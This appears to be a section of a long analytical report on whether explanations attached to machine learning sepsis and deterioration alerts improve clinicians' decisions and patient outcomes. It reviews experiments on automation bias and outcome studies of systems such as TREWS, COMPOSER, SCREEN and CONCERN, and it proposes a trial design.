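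A subtler difficulty is that treatment can lower a model's measured performance. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If staff respond with early antibiotics and prevent 10 of those cases, the hospital records 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones. The measured positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20% because the alerts led to effective treatment.

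Duckworth and colleagues suggest that if performance falls while attributions stay stable, the cause is concept shift. In this example they would be right, since patients with the same inputs now have a lower observed risk. But retraining the model on the new data would teach it that these patients are fairly safe, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. Staff might then stop treating them early, and the sepsis would return.

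Alerts can also make a model look more accurate, as may have happened in Houston, by prompting the orders that define sepsis.

A silent trial, in which the software calculates scores but doesn't show them to staff, can measure performance without this interference. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends one before a model goes live. Repeating it later would show whether the model still works, but staff wouldn't get alerts during the trial.

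## Do clinicians decide better when they see an explanation?

There is little evidence that they do. Clinicians often like explanations and say they trust a model more when it explains its advice. But when researchers gave clinicians the same advice with and without explanations, the explanations hardly changed their decisions and gave little protection against bad advice.

### Liking, trust, agreement and correct decisions

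Suppose a hospital adds attributions to its sepsis alerts and wants to know whether they help. It could ask staff whether they like the display or trust the model more. It could count how often doctors agree with the model, for example by ordering antibiotics after an alert. Or it could measure how often doctors decide correctly, treating the patients who have sepsis and not the others. Correct decisions are what matter to patients, and doctors can make fewer of them even if staff like the display, trust the model more and agree with it more often.

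Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis alerts are correct. Without explanations, doctors act on 18 of the 20 correct alerts and 32 of the 80 false ones. Explanations make the alerts more convincing, so doctors act on 19 correct alerts and 56 false ones. Agreement with the model rises from 50 alerts to 75. One more patient with sepsis gets treated, but 24 more patients get tests or antibiotics they don't need. A useful test has to include cases where the model is wrong, because a researcher who tested only the correct alerts would see the improvement from 18 to 19 and miss the harm.

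*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. It cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

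Sepsis alerts may mislead staff less. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas a nurse who gets mostly false alarms may learn to dismiss them all. That habit is also dangerous, so a good explanation would have to correct it without making staff trust the alerts too much.

### Weak advice on difficult cases

The largest of the recent experiments in intensive care tested different ways of presenting AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six difficult cases based on real patients in MIMIC-IV. For each case, the physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Five experts had rated every option without seeing the AI's advice,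 and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

The model found 100 similar moments in past patients' care, grouped them by treatment, and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format of advice and withheld the advice for one case.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians always followed it |
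|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation led to significantly better choices than a list of options to avoid, but its advantage over no advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). No group saw the same recommendation with and without an explanation, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about explanations. It does suggest that more information doesn't necessarily help, since physicians who saw several options did about as well as those with no advice. Some of them found it frustrating to get conflicting options with similar confidence.

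Sivaraman and colleagues argue that a single recommendation made physicians reconsider the case and adapt the advice. When the advice was poor, physicians chose a plan one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice, and these nearby plans were often optimal. But the increase was not significant (p = 0.09), and only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case.

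More simply, physicians did much better than the 31.8% expected from always following the recommendation because they chose the exact treatment recommended in only 26.8% of decisions and otherwise used their own judgement, which was already right nearly half the time. They also moved towards the exact recommendation by a similar amount whether it was good or poor, which suggests some automation bias.

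### Does adding reasons change a prescription?

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tests this more directly. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors used a computer to prescribe hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis. Each doctor decided some cases without help, some after seeing what other doctors had prescribed, some with doses suggested by an AI, and some with suggested doses plus a simple explanation that attributed the suggestion to the patient's measurements.

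The AI's suggestions clearly influenced doctors, but adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Compared with cases where doctors had no help, the suggestions changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one. The vasopressor dose changed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation.

Nagendran and colleagues measured how much doctors changed their prescriptions, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients. Their results therefore don't show whether the changes were improvements, since even a large change could have come from automation bias.

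The doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, with an average of 2.22 out of 5 from trainees and 1.97 from senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't find out whether explanations affect its doctors' decisions by asking them how useful the explanations are.

Some doctors complained that the highlighted measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that if a model has found patterns doctors don't normally use, an accurate explanation of those patterns may not persuade them.

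Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive care clinicians use AI treatment advice for real sepsis cases. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often followed one part of its advice and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call "negotiation". In the 2026 experiment, physicians similarly tended to accept the advice on fluids and adjust the advice on vasopressors. A study that counts only full acceptance would miss this partial influence.

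*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports that clinicians in the 2023 study also found comparisons between alternative treatments particularly persuasive. Yet in the 2026 experiment, physicians who saw several options did no better than physicians with no advice. The two displays differed, but the contrast is a reason not to choose a display just because clinicians find it convincing.

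### A deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations could keep a faulty model from misleading clinicians. In a randomised experiment across 13 US states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased version. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

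Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The changes the researchers reported give these figures with AI:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The difference of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the loss in accuracy. Without explanations, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard prediction raised it.

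Some explanations gave clues that something was wrong by highlighting irrelevant features such as bone density, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This suggests that more faithful attributions would not be enough, because clinicians also have to notice a strange explanation and then distrust the prediction. The clinicians in this experiment were not intensive care specialists, and highlighted areas on an X-ray are quite different from a list of changing vital signs. Still, this experiment is the most relevant of the group because it had known correct answers, a faulty model and a comparison group without explanations.

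Other research on medical images gives mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviewed 51 studies, only six of which explicitly tested the safety of explanations. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of the cases where its classification was deliberately wrong. Haas and colleagues describe another study in which heatmaps made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong.

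Both studies that found a safety benefit used displays designed to counter overreliance. One display added "friction" to make clinicians think before accepting the advice, and the other presented contrasting arguments. A sepsis display could similarly show the evidence against an alert as prominently as the evidence for it. This requires a method that can show what lowered a score, and the Danish xAI-EWS system could not show that.

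### Dangerous doses in a simulated ICU

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a more realistic setting, using a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, then saw doses that the researchers had invented but presented as an AI's recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

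Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. At those rates, they would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and stopped about 44 of the 152 safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. The 29% for safe ones does not, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

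Every recommendation came with four types of explanation, including a list of the five most influential inputs. Eye tracking of 19 physicians showed that they looked at the AI screen 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe. But they didn't look more at the explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. They had probably recognised the danger from the dose itself. Since every physician saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether physicians would have done worse without them.

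These mistakes were also easier to spot than most false sepsis alerts. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that in a pilot of the cases, doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. A dose that is far too high looks wrong to a specialist, but a false sepsis alert can be based on the same signs as a true one.

In one unsafe case per physician, the "nurse" followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's decision. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a recommendation they had planned to stop. Social pressure could be stronger on a real ward, especially if colleagues believe the software is usually right.

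None of these intensive care experiments measured whether explanations help clinicians judge alerts correctly. To do so, researchers would need to show clinicians both true and false alerts, randomly include or omit the explanation, and compare the clinicians' decisions with what happened to the patients. They would also need a realistic share of false alerts, because clinicians may treat an alert differently if they know that four out of five are wrong.

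### What clinicians say they want

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They concluded that explanations are most useful to junior staff, who are still learning to interpret a patient's condition, and in complex or unfamiliar cases. Experienced clinicians may want reasons mainly when an alert surprises them. However, only two participants mentioned experience as a factor in who needs explanations, and only three of the 14 were junior.

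Seven participants wanted explanations that fit the way they already think about patients. These would be quicker to use, but they could also hide faults that look clinically sensible, such as the use of antibiotic orders in Epic's first model. But four participants said a plausible explanation could support or challenge their own view, and one senior doctor said they would rethink in response.

Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanations of the same prediction, each produced by a different method. The disagreement between them didn't worry participants much, as long as the prediction was accurate, and six said that accurate predictions mattered more than accurate explanations. But the researchers had chosen only cases in which the model was right, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would use conflicting explanations to recognise a false alarm.

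Experienced staff may also want reasons. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), five resident doctors and five nurses discussed alerts they had used at work. Less experienced staff tended to like the system, while more experienced clinicians complained about frequent interruptions. One of the main drawbacks was the lack of specific reasons for alerts.

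Junior staff may have the greatest need for explanations while also being the most likely to be misled by them. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 participants worried about AI making mistakes with apparent confidence. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a confident answer. The mammogram experiment supports this concern, since wrong suggestions misled the least experienced readers most. Access to a senior colleague may be a better safeguard than a longer explanation. In the simulated ICU, junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians.

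Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared types of explanation for time-series predictions. They showed 39 critical care and hospital medicine nurses and physicians five patients whom a recurrent network had identified as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The patients were on ordinary wards. Each participant saw three explanations of every prediction:

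- A temporal attribution came from integrated gradients.
- A counterfactual showed how the patient's record would have to change for the score to fall below the high-risk threshold.
- A rule gave a set of conditions that were enough to keep the patient above the threshold, such as a lactate over 1.4 and a heart rate over 92.

Attributions had the strongest positive effects on trust, understanding and influence, although nearly half of the participants preferred to see several types of explanation together. To measure influence, Brown and colleagues asked participants to rank the five measurements that best indicated the patient's risk, then let them change the ranking after each explanation. A changed ranking shows that the explanation affected the participant's thinking, but not that it improved their decision. All five patients were at high risk, and a clinician had checked that they appeared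 to be, so the study couldn't show whether explanations would also have increased trust in a wrong prediction.

Haas and colleagues found a similar preference among 15 German cardiovascular professionals, who judged a prototype that predicted worsening heart failure from laboratory results. Most preferred a SHAP chart. They also valued counterfactuals because these seemed to suggest what to do. The researchers warned against using counterfactuals to choose treatment without careful limits.

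Brown and colleagues' own example shows why. Their counterfactual brings a patient below the high-risk threshold partly by lowering the amount of oxygen the patient receives. Turning down a sick patient's oxygen could kill them, but the counterfactual, like an attribution, describes the model and not the effects of treatment.

### What staff reported after 362 real alerts

On a real ward, staff weigh an alert against everything they already know about the patient. Ginestra, Schweickert and colleagues (2019), in *Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, surveyed staff about 362 machine learning alerts for patients outside intensive care at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia, over six weeks in late 2016. They asked the nurse and the provider (the clinician directing treatment) for their views within six hours of each alert, and again after 48 hours.

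| | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis at the time of the alert | 13% | 40% |
| Identified new clinical findings after the alert | 24% | 13% |
| Reported that the alert changed management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful at six hours | 42% | 16% |

These percentages cover only people who replied. The first survey got responses from 180 nurses (50% of those asked) and 107 providers (30%). Staff who ignored the alerts may also have ignored the survey.

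Providers may have reported fewer changes because they more often suspected sepsis already. If so, telling them that a fast pulse and a rising lactate had triggered the alert would often have repeated what they knew. Nurses less often thought the patient had sepsis, so they might have gained more from the explanation. The survey didn't compare alerts with and without explanations, so it can't confirm this. It also relied on what staff said they had done, and the changes in management they reported were not necessarily correct.

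### Should hospitals validate models instead of explaining them?

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. They recommended that hospitals instead rely on rigorous testing of models, both where they were developed and elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

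Abgrall and colleagues give several arguments for this position. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, and their own decisions, such as whom to admit to intensive care, often rest partly on intuition. Explanations can also overload clinicians with information and make them too confident to notice a model's mistakes. In one study they cite, members of the public preferred accuracy to explanations in medical situations such as diagnosing a stroke.

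The comparison with paracetamol has limits because a model's accuracy, unlike a drug's chemistry, can change when a hospital buys new laboratory equipment. Epic's sepsis models performed very differently from one hospital to another, so hospitals that rely on validation have to repeat it locally and keep checking the results.

Validation can also hide problems if it reports only an average. In their 2026 experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues first tested their model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, following its advice was associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, who were among the patients doctors might most want help with. The researchers found this weakness by testing the model on these patients separately, without needing to explain any single recommendation.

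Supporters of explanations reply that doctors are responsible for their decisions and can't properly defend one they don't understand. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department unwell and mildly confused. The software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first, and she develops septic shock. Her beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, had prevented the fast pulse the model relied on to detect sepsis. Afterwards, the hospital can't tell her why the model discounted her confusion, because the vendor won't disclose how it works.

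If an attribution had shown that a normal pulse lowered the score, a doctor who knew about the beta-blocker would have had a good reason to distrust it. But this patient triggered no alert, so staff would have had little reason to open an explanation. Her case is stronger evidence for keeping attributions available to investigators than for displaying them with every alert. Testing the model separately on patients who take beta-blockers might have revealed the problem before she arrived.

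At the bedside, explanations could be most useful for helping clinicians tell true alerts from false ones. A hospital can learn from validation that four out of five alerts are false, but a nurse still won't know which four. Haas and colleagues expect explanations to help clinicians decide when to override a prediction, but clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had the chance to do this and mostly failed. Until researchers show that clinicians sort alerts better with explanations than without them, hospitals should test how explanations affect decisions before relying on them.

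## Have explained alerts improved patient outcomes?

Deaths fell at some hospitals after they introduced alerts that gave reasons, but there is no good evidence that the reasons helped. None of the studies below compared an alert with reasons to the same alert without them. Several also can't separate the effect of the alert from the effects of the training and extra attention that came with it.

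### TREWS: prompt and late responses

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine learning model for detecting sepsis, from Johns Hopkins University. Its main outcome study, published in 2022, included 590,736 monitored patients at five hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours than among those whose alert was not (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

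All of these patients had triggered an alert, so the study had no group without TREWS. It compared patients whose clinicians responded promptly with patients whose clinicians didn't. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that covers the study, notes that confounding remains possible because the study didn't randomise clinicians' responses.

Suppose a prompt response has no effect on survival. On a well-staffed ward, doctors confirm 80% of alerts within three hours, and 10% of patients with sepsis die. On an overstretched ward, they confirm 40% within three hours, and 16% die. With 1,000 patients with sepsis on each ward, the death rate is 12.0% after prompt responses (144 of 1,200) and 14.5% after late ones (116 of 800), a gap of 2.5 percentage points that comes entirely from the difference between the wards.

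Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have measured them, and health records contain little about how busy a ward was or how puzzling a patient looked. The bias could also make a prompt response look less useful than it is, if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients. The 3.3-point difference may well include a real benefit from earlier treatment, but the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* overstates the evidence when it describes a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

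TREWS did give reasons for its alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a page that listed the measurements in the model with the patient's values and starred the most important ones. To choose the stars, the software replaced each value with the population average and ranked the inputs by how much the predicted risk changed. This is occlusion, so it has the weaknesses described earlier. The stars also didn't show whether a value raised or lowered the predicted risk, so a star could mark a reassuring value.

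Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses, eight of them from critical care, at a 285-bed community hospital that used TREWS. The clinicians didn't think understanding how alerts were calculated was a main reason to use the system, and they had little time to explore which inputs mattered. Some wrongly believed that TREWS checked values against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. The clinicians had come to trust it after seeing how it behaved with different patients, and because of colleagues' recommendations and published tests.

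The developers also set TREWS to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting at this hospital, because clinicians wanted to be able to confirm warnings at the bedside. This makes alerts come somewhat later, but a doctor who can see that a patient is confused and breathing fast has less need for an on-screen explanation.

The interviews suggest that the stars had a small influence on how staff responded. The influence could have been larger, since doctors' opinions of explanations in the previous section's prescribing experiment didn't match how much they followed explained advice.

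### COMPOSER: fewer deaths than forecast

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis in the emergency departments of the University of California San Diego. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient with a high score, a pop-up warns of the risk and lists the model's "top reasons". The nurse can reply that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately. The average nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month, and in more than half of the replies, nurses said they would tell a doctor immediately.

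*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the model's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with a statistical forecast of 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to 22 fewer deaths. The hospital's full set of sepsis treatments and tests was given to 53.4% of patients, five percentage points above the forecast.

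The actual death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the reported benefit, come from a predicted rise that didn't happen, so they depend on the forecast being right. Some rise was plausible, because COMPOSER went live in December and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. The forecast also allowed for age, other illnesses, COVID-19 and how busy the departments were.

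Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, a "safety net" hospital, although both used the same alert, explained by the same kind of reasons. Local circumstances evidently mattered, but the study can't show which ones.

Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster treatment explains the lower mortality, because patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to tell a doctor. Their model predicts that an 80-year-old man with typical scores would get antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse made that promise, and 14.5 hours after triage if the nurse suspected no infection. This comparison has the same problem as the one in the TREWS study, because patients whose nurses suspected no infection probably had less obvious signs and would have waited longer for antibiotics anyway.

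The hospital also surveyed and trained its nurses, had doctors review silent alerts before the launch, and gave staff frequent feedback. Every nurse who got the alert also got the reasons for it, so the effect of the reasons can't be separated from the effects of the alert and the rest of the launch. In earlier tests, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, so most of the patients it flagged may not have had sepsis. The study didn't look at patients without sepsis, and nobody counted how many flagged patients received antibiotics they didn't need.

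### Why deaths can fall without any help from the alert

A before-and-after study mixes the effect of an alert with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, for example, mortality among patients with serious infections fell at all four English hospital groups studied after they introduced digital sepsis alerts. After adjustment for the mix of patients, admission patterns and existing trends, the fall was statistically significant at only one.

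An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* that early detection adds milder cases to the sepsis group, which lowers the group's death rate even if no patient's chance of survival improves. They call this ascertainment bias.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert.

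| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 | 1,114 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 | 52 |
| Deaths per 100 sepsis cases | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Deaths per 100,000 visits | 16.8 | 15.7 |

Deaths per sepsis case fell by 23%, and deaths per visit fell by 6%. The researchers rightly reported no significant change in mortality, but children got fluids about 17 minutes sooner.

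The same check weakens the San Diego result. The two departments recorded 7.2 sepsis cases a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 after it, while deaths among these patients stayed at about three every four days. Winter may have brought more sepsis. The patients' severity scores were also the same in both periods, which counts against a large increase in mild cases. Still, the rise in recorded cases is a reason to count deaths among all patients as well as among those diagnosed with sepsis.

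*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but pooling doesn't remove any bias that the studies' comparisons share.

### Calling the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, used the Epic Deterioration Index to alert its rapid response team, instead of relying on a busy ward nurse to notice the score. The team is a group of critical care staff who go to deteriorating patients. The index estimates the risk of serious decline from any cause and updates every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review describes three tiers: green up to 30, yellow up to 59 and red from 60. The software notified the team when a patient reached the red tier.

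Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports on the 2026 *NEJM AI* study, which covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Their death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The raw figures correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death. Adjusting for patients' risk reduces this to 18%, so about a quarter of the apparent benefit came from differences between the patients. HIT Consultant (2026) wrote that the study "proved" that the notifications drove the reduction. The researchers more cautiously credited a combination of training, greater awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic calls. One of them, Stephen O'Mahony, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

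Rutgers Health doesn't mention the alert giving any reasons. Reasons may have mattered less here because the alert prompted a specialist to examine the patient, so nobody had to judge the score from a screen.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied the same index on four general medicine wards of one academic hospital. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. If the threshold is 60, a patient who scores 61 is much like one who scores 59, but only the first triggers an alert. Both groups are in hospital over the same period, so a general improvement in care can't explain a difference between them. Among the study's 9,938 patients, the alert and the joint nurse–doctor response that followed it were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point fall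 in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

In the New Jersey study, more rapid response calls were the means of preventing deaths, while the study on the four wards counted fewer calls as success. Either can be right, depending on how staff are meant to respond to alerts, so a hospital can't tell from the number of calls alone whether its patients are better off. Regression discontinuity also can't isolate the effect of an explanation if the display is the same for every patient above the threshold.

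### What the randomised trials tested

Randomisation addresses confounding because who gets the alert depends on chance rather than on staff choice or the date. The trials differ widely in what they randomised, and some tested simple rules without machine learning.

The trials in intensive care were small. Arabi and colleagues summarise two trials of rule-based electronic screening, with 442 and 417 patients, neither of which found a benefit. In a third trial, with 142 patients, both groups had an electronic sepsis alert and one also had a machine learning model. The group with the model stayed in hospital for an average of 10.3 days, compared with 13.0 for the other group, and its death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower. This is a difference of about nine deaths, so a few more or fewer deaths in either group would have changed the result considerably.

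Two emergency department trials measured the speed of treatment. In a single-centre trial of 598 patients with sepsis, a warning from Epic's sepsis model plus an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). The first version of Epic's model ranked patients poorly in several independent tests, so much of the improvement may have come from involving the pharmacist. In a Thai trial, a machine learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

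SCREEN, the largest trial of sepsis screening, tested a rule-based alert that fired when a ward patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, at least 22 breaths a minute, or reduced alertness. Researchers randomised the order in which 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals would start using it. In this stepped-wedge design, the alert was hidden from staff on all the wards at first, then became visible on five more wards about every two months.

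Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, reports results for 60,055 patients. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

Both figures can be correct because most of the patients with visible alerts came later in the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. An invented example shows the effect:

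| | Silent alert | Visible alert |
|---|---|---|
| Early period | 200 deaths in 8,000 (2.5%) | 40 deaths in 2,000 (2.0%) |
| Late period | 100 deaths in 2,000 (5.0%) | 320 deaths in 8,000 (4.0%) |
| Total | 300 deaths in 10,000 (3.0%) | 360 deaths in 10,000 (3.6%) |

The alert cuts deaths by a fifth in each period, yet total deaths are higher with the alert. Adjusting for the period is therefore necessary in a stepped-wedge trial, but it makes the result depend on the statistical model. This dependence was greater during the pandemic, when patients changed from month to month and some wards became intensive care units.

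The alerts changed what staff did. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they couldn't. The share given new antibiotics during their ward stay rose from 72.2% to 80.8%. There were also signs of harm, with more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more patients starting dialysis and more *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. Resistant bacteria became slightly less common.

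Staff saw the words "possible sepsis alert" and a request to assess the patient. The protocol doesn't mention a list of reasons in the message, though anyone who knew the rule could work them out from the latest vital signs. Wards also received training before they switched to the visible alert, so even this randomised comparison tested the alert and the training together.

CONCERN, a machine learning system that warns of deterioration in general, has the most favourable result. It uses the pattern of nurses' record-keeping, since worried nurses check on patients and write notes more often. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a trial that randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems found in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu describes a display that marks each patient green, yellow or red.

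CONCERN is designed to use staff behaviour, which would be a shortcut in a sepsis model. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics learns nothing new from an alert based on that order. But the doctor may not know that a nurse is increasingly worried, and a CONCERN alert can convey this. Whether staff behaviour is a useful input therefore depends partly on who receives the alert, which an attribution doesn't show.

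| System | Comparison | Deaths | What staff saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Alerts confirmed within three hours or not | 3.3 points lower, adjusted | Measurements, the most important starred |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | 9.5%, against 11.4% forecast | "Top reasons" |
| Epic Deterioration Index, New Jersey | Before and after | 18.6%, down from 23.1% | Notice of a top-tier score |
| SCREEN (a rule) | Randomised wards | 3.2% and 3.1%; 15% lower risk after adjustment | "Possible sepsis alert" |
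| CONCERN | Randomised units | 0.55% and 0.95% | Green, yellow or red |

For the two systems that clearly displayed reasons, the only evidence on deaths comes from non-randomised studies. The two large randomised trials that found lower mortality tested alerts that relied on a short message and a colour. This suggests that an alert can help patients without giving reasons if somebody responds, though reasons may still be useful.

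### A trial that could isolate the explanation

To find out whether showing reasons helps, researchers would have to keep the model, the threshold, the recipients and the expected response the same, and randomise only whether the alert shows its reasons. This would be a fairer comparison than those in the studies above. The software would flag patients by the same rule in both groups, so researchers could follow everyone it flagged, whether or not a doctor later diagnosed sepsis. That would largely avoid ascertainment bias.

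Randomising individual patients would be simplest, but a nurse who has seen the reasons for 50 alerts may have learned what usually triggers them and apply that knowledge to patients whose alerts are shown without reasons. Henry and colleagues' interviews suggest that clinicians do learn this way. Randomising whole wards would reduce the problem but require more patients. The reasons should also appear on the alert itself, because busy staff may never open a second page.

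The trial would be more informative with a third group, whose alerts would list the patient's most abnormal recent results without trying to explain the model. If this list worked as well as the attributions, the benefit would come from saving staff a search through the chart, and the attributions' faithfulness to the model would not add to it.

The trial would need at least three outcomes:

- **Treatment of true cases:** how many flagged patients with sepsis got antibiotics promptly. Reviewers who don't know which display staff saw should decide who had sepsis, because the usual definitions depend on the orders that the display might influence.
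- **Unneeded antibiotics:** how many flagged patients without a bacterial infection received them.
- **Deaths:** among all flagged patients.

Researchers would have to read the first two together, because reasons that made doctors more sceptical of every alert would reduce both.

An effect on deaths would be by far the hardest to detect. A two-group trial would need about 27,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, and more if it randomised wards. The San Diego departments see about 2,900 such patients a year. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% in the share of false alerts followed by unneeded antibiotics would take about 2,900 false alerts. COMPOSER would produce that many in about 16 months if four in five of its alerts were false. One hospital system could therefore find out fairly quickly whether explaining alerts improves treatment, but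 a trial of deaths would need many hospitals.

It is feasible to test the parts of a sepsis programme separately. Syfrah (2025) lists a trial, due to start in February 2026, that combines two interventions and a control in a factorial stepped-wedge design. In a factorial trial, some groups get one intervention, some the other and some both, so researchers can estimate the effect of each. A hospital could run a similar trial with the alert's explanation as one of the interventions.

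## What explanations do regulators require, and what would they catch?

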